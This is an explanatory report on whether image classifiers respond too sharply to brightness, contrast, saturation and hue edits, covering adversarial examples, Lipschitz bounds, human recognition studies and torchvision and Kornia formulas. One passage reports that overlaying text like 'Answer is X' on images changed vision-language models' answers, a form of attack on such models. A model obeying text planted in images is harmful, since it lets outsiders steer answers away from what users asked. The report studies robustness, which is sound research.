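# Semantic discontinuity in image classifiers: how small changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue shift model outputs

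## What semantic discontinuity means and where the claim comes from

Semantic discontinuity is a fault that some researchers attribute to image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. A classifier has this fault if a change that doesn't alter a picture's meaning, such as a slight increase in brightness, shifts the model's internal numbers or its output as much as a change of content would. Wu, Sang and colleagues (2020) made this claim about ordinary photographs in *An Experimental Study of Semantic Continuity for Deep Learning Models*. The underlying concern dates to 2013, when researchers discovered that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to pixels could make a neural network mistake one object for another.

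A change to an image is semantic if it alters the correct answer to the task at hand, and non-semantic if it does not. The candidates for non-semantic changes in this report are mostly photometric edits, which alter the brightness, contrast, saturation (strength of colour) or hue (position on the colour wheel) of the whole image. Other papers use these terms differently. *SeFaR* (2026), which presents a method for testing neural networks, uses "semantic perturbation" for a change in a meaningful feature that should not affect the output, such as the thickness of a handwritten digit. Under the definition above, that change is non-semantic. *Beyond the Veil of Similarity* (Huang, Mezzi and colleagues, 2024) uses "semantic continuity" for a quantity that it measures in explanation methods as well as in models.

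### Images, classifiers and encoders

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three whole numbers, usually from 0 to 255, for its red, green and blue light. Many classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. We can therefore treat each of these images as a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and an edit as a step from one point to another.

A neural network transforms these numbers in layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training images. The list of numbers a layer computes for an image is the image's representation at that layer. The two layers that matter most here are the last, which produces the logits (one raw score per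 class), and the one before it, which produces the penultimate features.

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities (5, 3 and 2 give the same percentages), so logits can change a fair amount without affecting the label.

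Much of the evidence on this subject involves ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers, most of them grouped into residual modules. Each module computes a correction and adds it to its own input. The network is usually trained and tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and outputs one logit per class. ImageNet has about 1.2 million images for training and another 50 per class for validation, which checks the network on pictures outside its training set.

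Many networks now serve as general image encoders, whose representations people use to search for similar pictures or to build a small classifier on top. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) studied 47 encoders, grouped by how they were trained. Some, such as ResNet, learn from class labels. Others, such as DINO, learn without labels, typically by giving similar representations to altered copies of the same picture. CLIP and its relatives learn by matching images to their captions. An encoder without a classifier on top outputs no labels, so a test for semantic discontinuity has to begin with its representations.

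### From adversarial examples to ordinary edits

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the mappings that deep networks learn from input to output as "fairly discontinuous". Their evidence was the adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a model err. For a given picture, they searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network assign a chosen wrong class. People could not see the changes to ImageNet pictures, but the network labelled many of the altered pictures as ostriches.

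The size of the change did not explain the errors. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, a set of slides from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, compares adversarial changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with a typical size of 0.063, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a typical size of 0.1 left it at 51 per cent. The slides use a more careful heading for the finding, that the learned classifier "Isn't Perceptually Continuous". A speculative explanation in the slides is that even ten million training images leave wide gaps in a space of so many dimensions, and that training for accuracy on those images does little to constrain what the network does in the gaps.

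Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, disputed the idea that networks compute a discontinuous function. They argued that networks err because they behave too linearly. If a score is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, with weights of average size *m*, an attacker can raise it by *ε* × *m* × *n* by shifting each value by a small amount *ε* in the direction of its weight's sign. With 150,528 values, weights of average size 0.01 and a shift of one brightness level (1/255), the score rises by about 5.9, often enough to change the decision, even though the function is continuous. Goodfellow and his co-authors also found that the errors filled broad, connected regions, not the tiny, scattered pockets that a finely discontinuous function would produce.

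The argument had so far concerned inputs designed to cause errors. Wu and colleagues, who posted their paper in November 2020 and revised it in June 2024, extended it to otherwise ordinary photographs after everyday changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. They define semantic continuity to mean that a very small change in the meaning of the input changes the output only slightly, and they claim that deep networks commonly lack it. In their account, an edited copy's logits are far from the original's when they should be close, and the copy is sometimes misclassified. They attribute this to ordinary training, which treats an edited copy as one more example and never teaches the network that it belongs with the original. They support the claim with two-dimensional plots and comparisons of the distances between logits, and they propose adding a training penalty on the distance between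 original and copy.

The evidence from adversarial examples does not support this wider claim. In the weighted sum above, the attacker raised the score by 5.9 points by matching every shift to the sign of its weight. Brightening the picture by one level shifts all the values in the same direction, so the effects of positive and negative weights largely cancel. If the weights' signs were random, the score would typically move by about 0.015. Real weights are not random, and people brighten photographs by many levels at a time. Large effects are therefore still possible, but showing that they occur requires separate evidence.

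### Continuity and steepness

In mathematics, a function is continuous if one can keep the change in its output as small as one likes by making the change in its input small enough. Standard networks are continuous from pixels to probabilities because weighted sums, ReLU and softmax are all continuous, and a chain of continuous steps is continuous too.

Most networks also satisfy a stronger condition. A function *f* is Lipschitz continuous if there is a fixed number *K* such that, for any two inputs *u* and *v*,

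‖*f*(*u*) − *f*(*v*)‖ ≤ *K* ‖*u* − *v*‖,

where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. The smallest such *K*, the Lipschitz constant, is a speed limit on the output. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the constants of the usual parts: 1 for ReLU, 1/4 for the S-shaped sigmoid function and 1/2 for softmax. It follows that probabilities move at most half as far as the logits behind them. For layers in sequence one multiplies the constants, and a residual module has a constant of at most 1 plus that of its correction. Self-attention, the operation with which transformer networks combine information from different parts of an image, is an exception. It has a finite constant within any bounded region but none that holds for all conceivable inputs. Pixel values are bounded, so the exception matters little for real images.

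Only the predicted label changes abruptly. If the logit for dog rises even slightly above the logit for cat, the output switches from "cat" to "dog", and every classifier with at least two labels must switch somewhere.

The complaint is really that a classifier's score changes steeply with a property, such as brightness, that has nothing to do with what the photograph shows. This can happen even when the score is continuous. Suppose that two invented models receive only the brightness *b* of a cat photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1, and output a score, with "cat" for scores above zero and "dog" for the rest. Model A gives a score of 4 up to *b* = 0.50, loses 100 points per unit of brightness until *b* = 0.55, and stays at −1 from there on. Model B also gives 4 at *b* = 0.50 but loses only 2 points per unit. Both are Lipschitz continuous, with constants of 100 and 2. Brightening a photograph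 from 0.50 to 0.545 lowers model B's score from 4 to 3.91, but it lowers model A's score from 4 to −0.5, which changes the label from "cat" to "dog".

"Discontinuity" is therefore a loose word for steepness, and a network with a finite Lipschitz constant can still be discontinuous in this sense. The constant is also hard to find for a real network. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) bounds it from below by the steepest slope at actual training images and from above by the product of the limits for each layer. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The paper's other tests suggest that the true constant is near the lower bound. In a toy problem with two inputs and three classes, the lower bound was 135.8, a dense search of the whole input area gave 144.2, and the upper bound was 389.1.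 The function was steepest near the boundaries between classes.

Even an exact constant would measure the wrong thing, because it relates the output to pixel distance, while the complaint is about how the output changes with meaning. Raising all 150,528 values of a picture by 10 levels moves it about 3,880 in pixel distance. Turning a nine-by-nine-pixel white patch black moves it about as far, and a patch of that size could hide the one digit that a task is about. Photometric edits often move a picture far in pixel distance while barely changing its meaning, unlike the nearly invisible changes of 2013.

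Kamberov (2025), in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, uses a strict definition of discontinuity based on human discrimination instead of pixel distance. A classifier's labelling is discontinuous at an image if it gives a different label to another image that a person cannot tell from the first. Kamberov shows two pictures of a cat that most people cannot distinguish, but the network MobileNetV2 labels one a tabby and the other a Persian. Some tasks allow no continuous classifier under this definition. For example, patches of grey can run from black to white in steps too fine to notice, so anyone who divides them into "dark" and "light" must separate two patches that look alike. The definition is too narrow for the claim about photometric edits, because people can usually see that a photograph has become brighter, even though they do not change their minds about what is in it.

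### Three claims of different strength

A non-semantic change by definition changes an image's meaning by zero, so we can't divide the change in output by the change in meaning. If we required the output not to change at all, nearly every network would fail. A claim of semantic discontinuity therefore needs some other standard for judging the change in output, and it splits into separate claims that need different evidence.

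The weakest claim is that an edit moves the representation. A stronger claim is that the edit moves it farther than the distance to a same-class image, meaning a different photograph with the same label. Wu and colleagues chose this form, which comes closest to the idea of a harmless change acting like a change of content. A third claim, that the label changes, has the plainest practical consequences. Model A can illustrate all three claims if we add a second photograph of a cat with a score of 2.5, which is 1.5 away from the original.

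| Brightness after the edit | Score | Distance from the original | Label | Strongest claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no edit) | 4.0 | 0 | cat | none |
| 0.51 | 3.0 | 1.0 | cat | the representation moves |
| 0.53 | 1.0 | 3.0 | cat | it moves farther than the same-class distance |
| 0.545 | −0.5 | 4.5 | dog | the label changes |

The order in the table does not always hold. If a photograph has a score of 0.05, a drop of only 0.1 changes its label to dog, and that is far less than the distance of 1.5 between the two cats. Whether a label changes therefore depends as much on how close the image was to a boundary as on how far the edit moved it.

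The opposite case, in which the representation moves a long way but the answer stays the same, also occurs in practice. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. They shifted, cropped, scaled and rotated the pictures or laid text over them, but made no photometric edits. In their main experiment, with a small model from the Qwen3-VL family, shifting a picture changed the answer in 6.2 per cent of trials, and adding text such as "Answer is X" changed it in 19.2 per cent. The models often kept their answer while the representation moved substantially. With overlaid text, the smallest model's representation moved almost as far as the typical distance between unrelated pictures, which tend to lie farther apart than pictures of the same class. A written instruction is hardly a harmless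 edit, however, and Wani and colleagues treat it as a kind of attack. Still, their results are a good reason to measure representations and labels separately, because a model may move a long way towards a different answer while still giving the same one.

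## Deciding which image changes carry no meaning

A test for semantic discontinuity needs edits that don't change the correct answer. Otherwise, it will count a classifier's correct response to an edit as a fault. Wu and colleagues assume that human classification decisions are insensitive to their four edits, which change brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, but they cite no experiment for this. Psychologists have tested parts of the assumption, and it holds better for some edits and objects than for others.

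### Four tests for a harmless change

People who call a change harmless may be using any of four tests. A change passes the label test if the correct answer to the task stays the same. It passes the viewer test if people give the same answer for the original and changed pictures, and the invisibility test if they can't tell the two apart. It passes the capture test if it affects only how someone took the picture, such as the exposure or the lens, and not what was in front of the camera.

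The tests give the same result in easy cases, such as a photograph of a cat made one level brighter. However, for any two tests, some change counts as harmless under one but not the other.

| Change | Task | Same correct answer | Same answer from people | Invisible | Only capture differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph made one level brighter | name the animal | yes | yes | yes | yes |
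| Red car turned blue | name the object | yes | yes | no | no |
| Dog photograph at 1 per cent contrast | name the animal | yes | no | no | yes |
| Photograph made much brighter | is it overexposed? | no | no | no | yes |
| Grey patch made one level lighter, across the dividing line | is it dark or light? | no | yes | yes | yes |

People would still call the blue car a car, but they would notice the colour change at once, and no ordinary camera setting turns red paint blue. At 1 per cent contrast, people can no longer recognise the dog, although it is still in the picture and heavy stray light in a lens could have a similar effect. A program that detects overexposed photographs has to respond to brightness, even though brightness is purely a matter of how the photograph was taken. The grey patches are Kamberov's example.

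This report defines a non-semantic change by the label test. Editing an image file never alters what was photographed, so the correct answer must be the one the task's rules give for what the edited picture shows. The other tests are useful only as evidence about that answer. The invisibility test would exclude most photometric edits of interest but still admit the grey patches. A tester can apply the capture test without asking anyone, but it fails whenever the task depends on light or colour.

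The viewer test gives the best evidence, if one distinguishes between two outcomes. When people confidently give a different answer after the edit, the edit has probably changed the correct label. When they can't tell what the image shows, the label may be the same, but the edit is too large to fairly expect a classifier to recognise the object.

### How contrast and colour affect human recognition

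*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) measured how well people recognise objects as contrast falls. Five observers saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a patch of visual noise that limits further processing in the brain. They then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. Each observer completed 1,280 trials across eight contrast levels and never saw the same photograph twice.

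At full contrast, the observers and two networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, all had average accuracies between 91 and 94 per cent. As contrast fell, GoogLeNet and the older network AlexNet lost accuracy faster than people did. At 1 per cent contrast, people were guessing, which gives 6.25 per cent accuracy with 16 categories. VGG-16 still reached 17.5 per cent, so the pictures still contained some information about the objects. Reducing contrast is therefore harmless over part of the range, but not at the lowest levels.

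The same study tested removing colour entirely, the extreme case of lower saturation. This lowered accuracy by 1.88 per cent for people and 4.81 per cent for the networks. The human loss was not statistically significant, but there were only three observers and they differed in how well they coped, so the result doesn't rule out a real loss.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, extended this work to twelve kinds of distortion, 82,880 trials and newer networks, including ResNet-152. In one experiment they swapped each colour for its opponent, roughly red for green and blue for yellow. Networks performed about as well as people on these pictures and on greyscale ones. People did slightly better than networks at low contrast and much better with noise or blur.

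These results support Wu and colleagues' assumption, but the choice of categories favours it. The 16 categories were five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six household objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). Hardly anyone identifies a chair or a bicycle by its colour, but colour does help people identify objects such as lemons and fire engines.

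Tanaka and Presnell (1999), in *Color diagnosticity in object recognition*, tested this difference. An object is colour-diagnostic if people strongly associate it with one colour that helps to tell it from similar things. To find such objects, they gave 30 students the names of 48 objects and ten seconds per name to list three visible features. The students then wrote down each object's typical colour. For twelve objects, at least 80 per cent of the students both put the colour first in their list of features and agreed on what it was. These were the taxi, fire engine, lemon, lime, radish, banana, lettuce, broccoli, stop sign, corn, carrot and brick. The chair did not qualify because, although 90 per cent of the students said that it is typically brown, none listed the colour first. None of the twelve is among the 16 categories of Geirhos and colleagues, which do include chair, dog and bird,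 all from Tanaka and Presnell's list of objects with weak links to colour.

In their most informative experiment, 30 other students read a word and then pressed a key to show whether the next picture matched it. Each object appeared in its usual colour, in grey and in a wrong colour, such as blue for a banana.

| Mean time to confirm the object | Usual colour | Grey | Wrong colour |
|---|---|---|---|
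| Colour-diagnostic objects | 612 ms | 667 ms | 718 ms |
| Other objects | 630 ms | 635 ms | 662 ms |

The differences were reliable for the colour-diagnostic objects but not for the others. Tanaka and Presnell also addressed two other possible explanations. Students who expected either a banana or a cucumber might have looked only for yellow, so in another experiment 36 students named pictures without any prompt, and colour still helped only with the colour-diagnostic objects. Colour-diagnostic objects might also have less distinctive shapes, so the matching experiment compared them with objects that people recognised about equally fast in grey. The evidence that the result would extend to new objects is weaker, because the difference between the two groups fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.08) in an analysis that treated the objects as the random sample.

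The students rarely gave a wrong answer, even when the object was the wrong colour. Across both groups of objects, they made errors in 2 per cent of trials with the usual colour, 3 per cent with grey and 5 per cent with a wrong colour. A blue banana is harder to recognise than a yellow one, but people still recognise it as a banana. The edit therefore passes the viewer test for almost all of these pictures, even though people are sensitive to it.

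Other studies also find that colour helps, but they differ on when. *Color improves object recognition in normal and low vision* (Wurm, Legge and colleagues, 1993) found that people name foods faster in colour, and that the gain depends on how typical the picture is of its food, not on how diagnostic the food's colour is. Tanaka and Presnell replied that most foods have highly diagnostic colours, which leaves too little variation for a correlation to appear.

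*The role of color in object recognition* (Bramão et al., 2011) pooled 35 experiments with 1,535 participants. It expressed the benefit of colour as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data. The benefit was 0.28 overall, 0.43 for colour-diagnostic objects and 0.18 for other objects, where it was only marginally significant. These figures are for speed, because people in such experiments make too few errors for accuracy to be informative. The experiments compared normal colour with greyscale, so the results are relevant to saturation but provide little evidence about hue.

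Strong colour changes can also reduce accuracy. *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020) compared people and networks and found that laying a primary colour over the whole picture lowered the median accuracy of 63 people from 85.71 to 80.95 per cent, and that of three networks from 76.19 to 38.10 per cent. The human loss was statistically significant, but the networks' much larger loss was not, because there were only three networks and they differed widely. An overlay resembles coloured light more than a change of hue, but the result shows that people tolerate colour changes imperfectly.

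The edits of Wu and colleagues differ slightly from those tested in these experiments. Wu and colleagues added 16, 32, 48 or 64 levels of brightness, multiplied contrast and saturation by factors from 1.25 to 2, and shifted hue by 0.1 to 0.4. The human studies instead reduced contrast and removed colour, and none varied brightness by itself. People can very plausibly name most objects after a moderate increase in brightness, but adding 64 levels turns every value above 191 into the maximum of 255, which could make a white cat on snow disappear. Hue is the doubtful case because, if 1 stands for a full turn of the colour wheel, as is usual, even the smallest shift of 0.1 is 36 degrees, enough to turn lemon yellow into the green of a lime.

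### Colour matters more for some classes than for others

Whether the green lemon needs a new label depends on which labels are available. ImageNet has a class for lemons and none for limes, so "lemon" remains the best answer. In a program that sorts fruit into lemons and limes, the same edit could change the correct answer. ImageNet also has difficult cases, such as its separate classes for red, grey and Arctic foxes, where coat colour is an important clue.

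The effects of training with such edits also vary by class. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with colour jitter, which makes random photometric edits to training pictures while keeping their labels. They applied the jitter with a probability of one half and an intensity of 0.1 for each of the four properties. In the standard PyTorch tool, that intensity changes brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 10 per cent and shifts hue by up to 36 degrees in either direction. Average accuracy rose by about 0.1 per cent, and stronger or more frequent jitter lowered it. Most classes gained accuracy from the mild jitter, but a significant number lost accuracy, and the network confused some classes with each other more often.

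Colour may carry meaning for the classes that lost accuracy, but the long list of affected classes that Kirichenko and colleagues discuss is not evidence of this. The list comes from their main experiments on random cropping, in which the network trains on randomly chosen parts of each picture. Under strong cropping, the network more often misclassified academic gowns as mortarboards and sombreros as cowboy hats. Such errors have more to do with objects that appear together or have similar shapes than with colour.

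Their explanation of the cropping results could also apply to colour. A tight crop of a car may show little more than a wheel but still be labelled "car". The network then learns to label pictures of wheels "car", and accuracy on wheels falls. The misleading examples come from the cars, so the remedy is to crop the cars less severely. Similarly, hue jitter could give some red foxes the colouring of grey foxes while keeping the label "red fox", and the resulting errors would appear among the grey foxes. In *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, Angelakis and Rass (2024) also studied random cropping, including on datasets unlike ImageNet, and they too treat the safety of a transformation as dependent on the class.

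Some measured losses in accuracy are not real errors, because ImageNet gives each picture one label even if several would be correct. It also has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Kirichenko and colleagues therefore rescored their cropping results using human-checked labels that allow several correct answers per picture. The average loss for the 50 classes that strong cropping harmed most fell from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. For many of these classes, training had mainly changed which of two acceptable answers the network gave.

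Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024) argue in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* that uneven effects across classes are a general result of training for average accuracy, which rewards gains in many classes even if they lower accuracy in a few others. Edited training pictures are one cause among several. Chance also affects the results, because with 50 validation pictures per class, a single picture changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points. A class that does worse after colour jitter is therefore worth checking with human viewers, but the drop alone doesn't show that its colour carries meaning.

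### When a model misses a change that matters

Testing only for semantic discontinuity can favour a model that responds to too little. A classifier that gives every picture the same output passes all such tests but is useless. A model also errs when a change alters the correct answer and its own answer stays the same. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues named this fault excessive invariance in 2018. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that defences against small adversarial changes can make it worse. They made small changes to pictures that led human viewers to assign them to a different class, but networks trained to withstand changes of that size kept their original answers.

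Wu and colleagues looked for a related fault using edits that destroy a picture's content. In one experiment they shifted the red layer of a picture towards the lower right, shifted the green layer half as far, and left the blue layer in place. Pixels pushed off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. Larger shifts turned the pictures into blocks of colour that people found hard to interpret, but the networks could still recognise some of them. In other experiments they scrambled the pixels in the middle of the picture, where they estimated that more than 95 per cent of ImageNet photographs have their main content, or cut the picture into tiles and shuffled them. The networks still recognised some pictures after severe shuffling, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the use of texture and other non-semantic information.

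The sliding layers are weaker evidence than the scrambled pixels. Anyone who knows how far the layers moved can slide them back and recover the photograph exactly, so the edit hides the content from people without removing it. As with the dog at 1 per cent contrast, the viewer test and the label test give different results. Scrambling removes most of the object, but the background remains, and open water is still some evidence for a boat.

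A single limit on pixel distance cannot prevent both kinds of error. Suppose a classifier must keep its answer whenever an edit moves a picture by less than some limit. Wu and colleagues' mildest brightness edit, 16 levels, moves a picture farther than the nine-by-nine-pixel black patch described earlier, which could hide the digit that distinguishes 30 from 80 on a distant speed-limit sign. Any limit loose enough to include the brighter picture therefore also includes the patched sign, and the classifier would have to keep its answer even with the digit hidden. If the limit were strict enough to exclude the patched sign, it would exclude the brighter picture too, and the classifier's output could change sharply with brightness without breaking the rule.

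Choosing a separate limit for each kind of edit removes this conflict, because brightness no longer shares a scale with painted patches. However, a single limit for hue may not suit every task. A hue shift of 36 degrees is harmless in a program that recognises vehicles, but it may change the correct label in one that separates lemons from limes. The limit therefore has to depend on the task and sometimes on the class.

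### Conflicting uses of the word "semantic"

The terminology makes these distinctions easy to miss. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) uses its title phrase for altered images that still show a human viewer the same object but receive a different label from the model. "Semantic" there refers to the meaning that the edit preserves, whereas this report calls such changes non-semantic.

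Their definition is a version of the viewer test. In symbols, for a picture *x*, a classifier *F* and human vision Ω, they look for a picture *x*\* such that

Ω(*x*\*) = Ω(*x*) and *F*(*x*\*) ≠ *F*(*x*).

A computer can't evaluate Ω, so Hosseini and Poovendran replace the first condition with a rule about pixels. They shift the hue and saturation of the whole picture and leave its "value" (the largest of each pixel's red, green and blue numbers) unchanged. They justify the rule by people's shape bias, the tendency to name new things by shape more than by other properties. This assumption is reasonable for their pictures, which come from the ten classes of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, but it would not be for fruit. They also describe their changes as "not visible", meaning that the result looks smooth and natural. Many of the changes would be obvious at a glance, because the hue can turn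 by any angle.

Other authors place colour among the features that give an object its meaning. Tanaka and Presnell contrast two families of theories in psychology. In edge-based theories, people first recognise an object by matching its shape alone to a stored representation that doesn't include colour. In surface-plus-edge theories, the stored representation can include colour and texture. Someone who holds an edge-based theory might call turning a banana blue a non-semantic change, while someone who holds a surface-plus-edge theory might call it semantic, although both would expect most people to identify the object as a banana.

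The phrase "semantically-preserving" also needs care. Jiang and colleagues apply it to common edits to training images, including random cropping, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that cropping can make a car look like a wheel. When any of these terms appears, readers should check whether the edit changes the correct label and who made that judgment.

### Choosing and checking the edits

A tester should first write the task as a question with a fixed list of answers, because how far the hue of a lemon or a red fox can shift without changing the correct answer depends on the alternatives. The tester should also set rules for difficult cases, such as whether a picture may have several correct labels and when it is too dark to judge.

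The next step is to find the classes that may depend on colour or brightness. Tanaka and Presnell's listing exercise takes little effort: people are given the class names and list three visible features of each. Every class for which they often list a colour first should be flagged. Pairs of classes that differ mainly in colour, such as the foxes, should be flagged even if nobody lists their colours first.

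Each edit then needs a lower and an upper limit. Viewers can check a range such as "between 32 levels darker and 32 levels brighter", but "brightness" alone is too vague to test. For the flagged classes, hue should have a much narrower range than the other edits, and in some tasks no hue change will be safe.

Finally, human raters should label a sample of pictures at the ends of each range, where their answers are most likely to change. Each rater should see only one version of a photograph, the original or the edited copy, because someone who has seen a yellow lemon will recognize the same lemon when it is edited to look green. Raters should have no time limit, since the aim is to establish the correct answer. They should also have a "cannot tell" option, to separate pictures whose label has changed from pictures that have become unrecognizable.

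The tester needs results for unedited pictures as well as edited ones, because people make mistakes on both. Suppose raters give the expected label to 94 per cent of 300 originals and 93 per cent of 300 other photographs made 32 levels brighter. The difference of one percentage point has a margin of error of about four points, so the true loss could be anything from nothing to about five points. If the figure for a hue shift of 0.2 is 80 per cent, the tester should check which classes account for the loss. The shift may be harmless for vehicles but unacceptable for fruit, in which case the two groups need different ranges. A random sample from 1,000 classes would contain very few pictures of any one fruit, so the tester should draw extra pictures from the flagged classes and report their results separately.

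## Applying the four edits and following them through the network

A limit such as "contrast up to 1.25" does not fully define an edit, because the same name and number refer to different formulas in different software libraries. Two common libraries, torchvision and Kornia, use different formulas for all four edits, so a tester has to record the formula as well as the setting.

### The four formulas

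This example uses an orange pixel with red, green and blue values of (200, 120, 40), in an image whose average grey level is 110. In the formulas, *p* is any one of the pixel's three values and *p*′ is that value after the edit.

The simplest way to change brightness is to add a constant *c* to every value:

*p*′ = *p* + *c*.

Adding 16 gives (216, 136, 56), with the same differences between the three values as before.

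A contrast edit stretches all values away from the image's mean grey level *m*:

*p*′ = *m* + *k* × (*p* − *m*).

With *k* = 1.25, the red value moves from 90 to 112.5 above the mean, and the blue value moves from 70 to 87.5 below it. Dropping the fractions gives the pixel (222, 122, 22).

A saturation edit uses the same stretch, but around the pixel's own grey level *g*:

*p*′ = *g* + *k* × (*p* − *g*), where *g* = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue.

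Green has the largest weight because it contributes most to how light a colour looks. The orange pixel has a grey level of about 134, so *k* = 1.25 gives (216, 116, 16). Setting *k* to 0 turns the picture grey, and a pixel that is already grey never changes.

A hue edit converts the pixel to HSV, rotates the hue, and converts the result back to red, green and blue. HSV describes a colour by its hue, its saturation (the gap between the largest and smallest of the red, green and blue numbers, divided by the largest) and its value (the largest of the three). The orange pixel has a hue of 30 degrees, a saturation of 0.8 and a value of 200. Rotating its hue by 0.1 of the circle, or 36 degrees, gives (184, 200, 40), a yellow-green, and rotating it by 0.4 gives (40, 200, 184), a turquoise.

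The hue edit also makes the pixel lighter. The yellow-green pixel has a grey level of about 177, which is 42 levels above the original, because HSV's "value" does not measure how light a colour looks. A hue shift can therefore affect even a network that receives only greyscale pictures.

### The same setting in two libraries

The contrast, saturation and hue formulas above are those in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._color*. For brightness, torchvision multiplies the pixel values instead of adding to them. Multiplying by 1.08 also raises red to 216, but raises green only to about 130 and blue to 43. Multiplication leaves black pixels black, much as a longer exposure would, while addition brightens dark and light areas by the same amount.

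Kornia makes different choices in its standard functions, as the results for the orange pixel show.

| Setting | torchvision | Kornia |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness 0.25 | (50, 30, 10) | (255, 184, 104) |
| Contrast 1.25 | (222, 122, 22) | (250, 150, 50) |
| Saturation 1.25 | (216, 116, 16) | (200, 100, 0) |
| Hue 0.1 | (184, 200, 40) | (200, 135, 40) |

Torchvision's brightness edit darkens the pixel by multiplying its values by 0.25, while Kornia's brightens it by adding a quarter of the full range. Kornia's contrast edit only multiplies the pixel values, so it is the same operation as torchvision's brightness edit. Kornia's saturation edit multiplies the HSV saturation, which for this pixel reaches its maximum of 1 at a factor of 1.25, so larger factors give the same colour. Kornia measures hue in radians, so a setting of 0.1 turns the hue by only 5.7 degrees.

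According to Kornia's documentation, other libraries follow different conventions. Kornia also has alternative functions that multiply brightness, adjust contrast about the mean and change saturation by blending with grey.

### Clipping, order and normalisation

At a contrast of 2.0, the formula gives (290, 130, −30) for the orange pixel. An ordinary image file can't store values above 255 or below 0, so the library clips the result to (255, 130, 0). Halving the contrast afterwards gives (182, 120, 55) instead of the original (200, 120, 40), because clipping has destroyed information. Clipping can also merge neighbouring shades, as with the white cat on snow, so it is the most likely way for a strong photometric edit to remove content. Testers should report the share of values that each edit clips.

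Kornia's documentation recommends gamma adjustment instead of large additions. This method scales values to between 0 and 1 and raises them to a power, which leaves pure black and pure white unchanged and keeps every other value in range. A power of 0.8 turns the orange pixel into about (210, 140, 58), close to the result of adding 16.

Clipping also makes the order of edits matter. Adding 64 to every value and then doubling the contrast about the new mean of 174 changes the orange pixel to (255, 194, 34). The reverse order gives (255, 194, 64), because the contrast edit clips the blue value at zero before 64 is added. Without clipping, both orders would give the same result. The colour jitter in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2._color* applies its four edits in a random order, so testers who combine edits should fix or record the order. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem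 by applying one edit at a time.

Normalisation follows the edits and is the last step before the network. Most ImageNet classifiers divide each value by 255, subtract a constant and divide by another. For red, the usual constants are 0.485 and 0.229, the mean and standard deviation over the training images. These constants are the same for every picture, so they do not cancel a brightness edit. Adding 16 levels raises every normalised value by about 0.27 or 0.28. Normalising each picture by its own mean and standard deviation would instead remove added brightness and stretched contrast almost completely, except for the effects of clipping.

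Edits have to come before normalisation. According to PyTorch's documentation, hue jitter does not work on negative values, which normalisation produces. Torchvision's other three edits run on such values without an error, but they clip values outside the range 0 to 1. Normalised values run from about −2.1 to 2.6, so clipping would remove detail from much of the picture. This programming mistake would make the classifier look extremely sensitive to brightness.

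### How strong the published settings are

Wu and colleagues applied each edit at four evenly spaced levels. The table lists the mildest and strongest settings for each edit, the resulting orange pixel, and that pixel's straight-line distance from the original in red, green and blue values.

| Edit | Level 1 | Pixel | Distance | Level 4 | Pixel | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | +16 | (216, 136, 56) | 28 | +64 | (255, 184, 104) | 106 |
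| Contrast | × 1.25 | (222, 122, 22) | 28 | × 2.0 | (255, 130, 0) | 69 |
| Saturation | × 1.25 | (216, 116, 16) | 29 | × 2.0 | (255, 106, 0) | 69 |
| Hue | 0.1 | (184, 200, 40) | 82 | 0.4 | (40, 200, 184) | 230 |

Some of these readings are inferences. The brightness settings must be amounts to add, because multiplying by 16 would turn almost any picture white. The paper gives no unit for hue. The unit is most likely a fraction of the circle, as in torchvision and the older Python imaging tools it imitates, but the brightness settings show that Wu and colleagues did not follow torchvision throughout. If they measured hue in radians, their strongest setting would be a turn of only 23 degrees, less than their mildest setting if the unit is a fraction of the circle. The strongest setting would then turn the orange pixel golden yellow instead of turquoise.

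On the more likely reading, level 1 is a small edit for brightness, contrast and saturation but not for hue. The hue edit moves the orange pixel about three times as far as any of the others, whether or not the new hue changes the correct answer. A larger output change at level 1 for hue than for brightness therefore doesn't show that a network is more sensitive to hue. At level 4, none of the edits is small. Brightness clips at least one of the pixel's values, and contrast and saturation each clip two.

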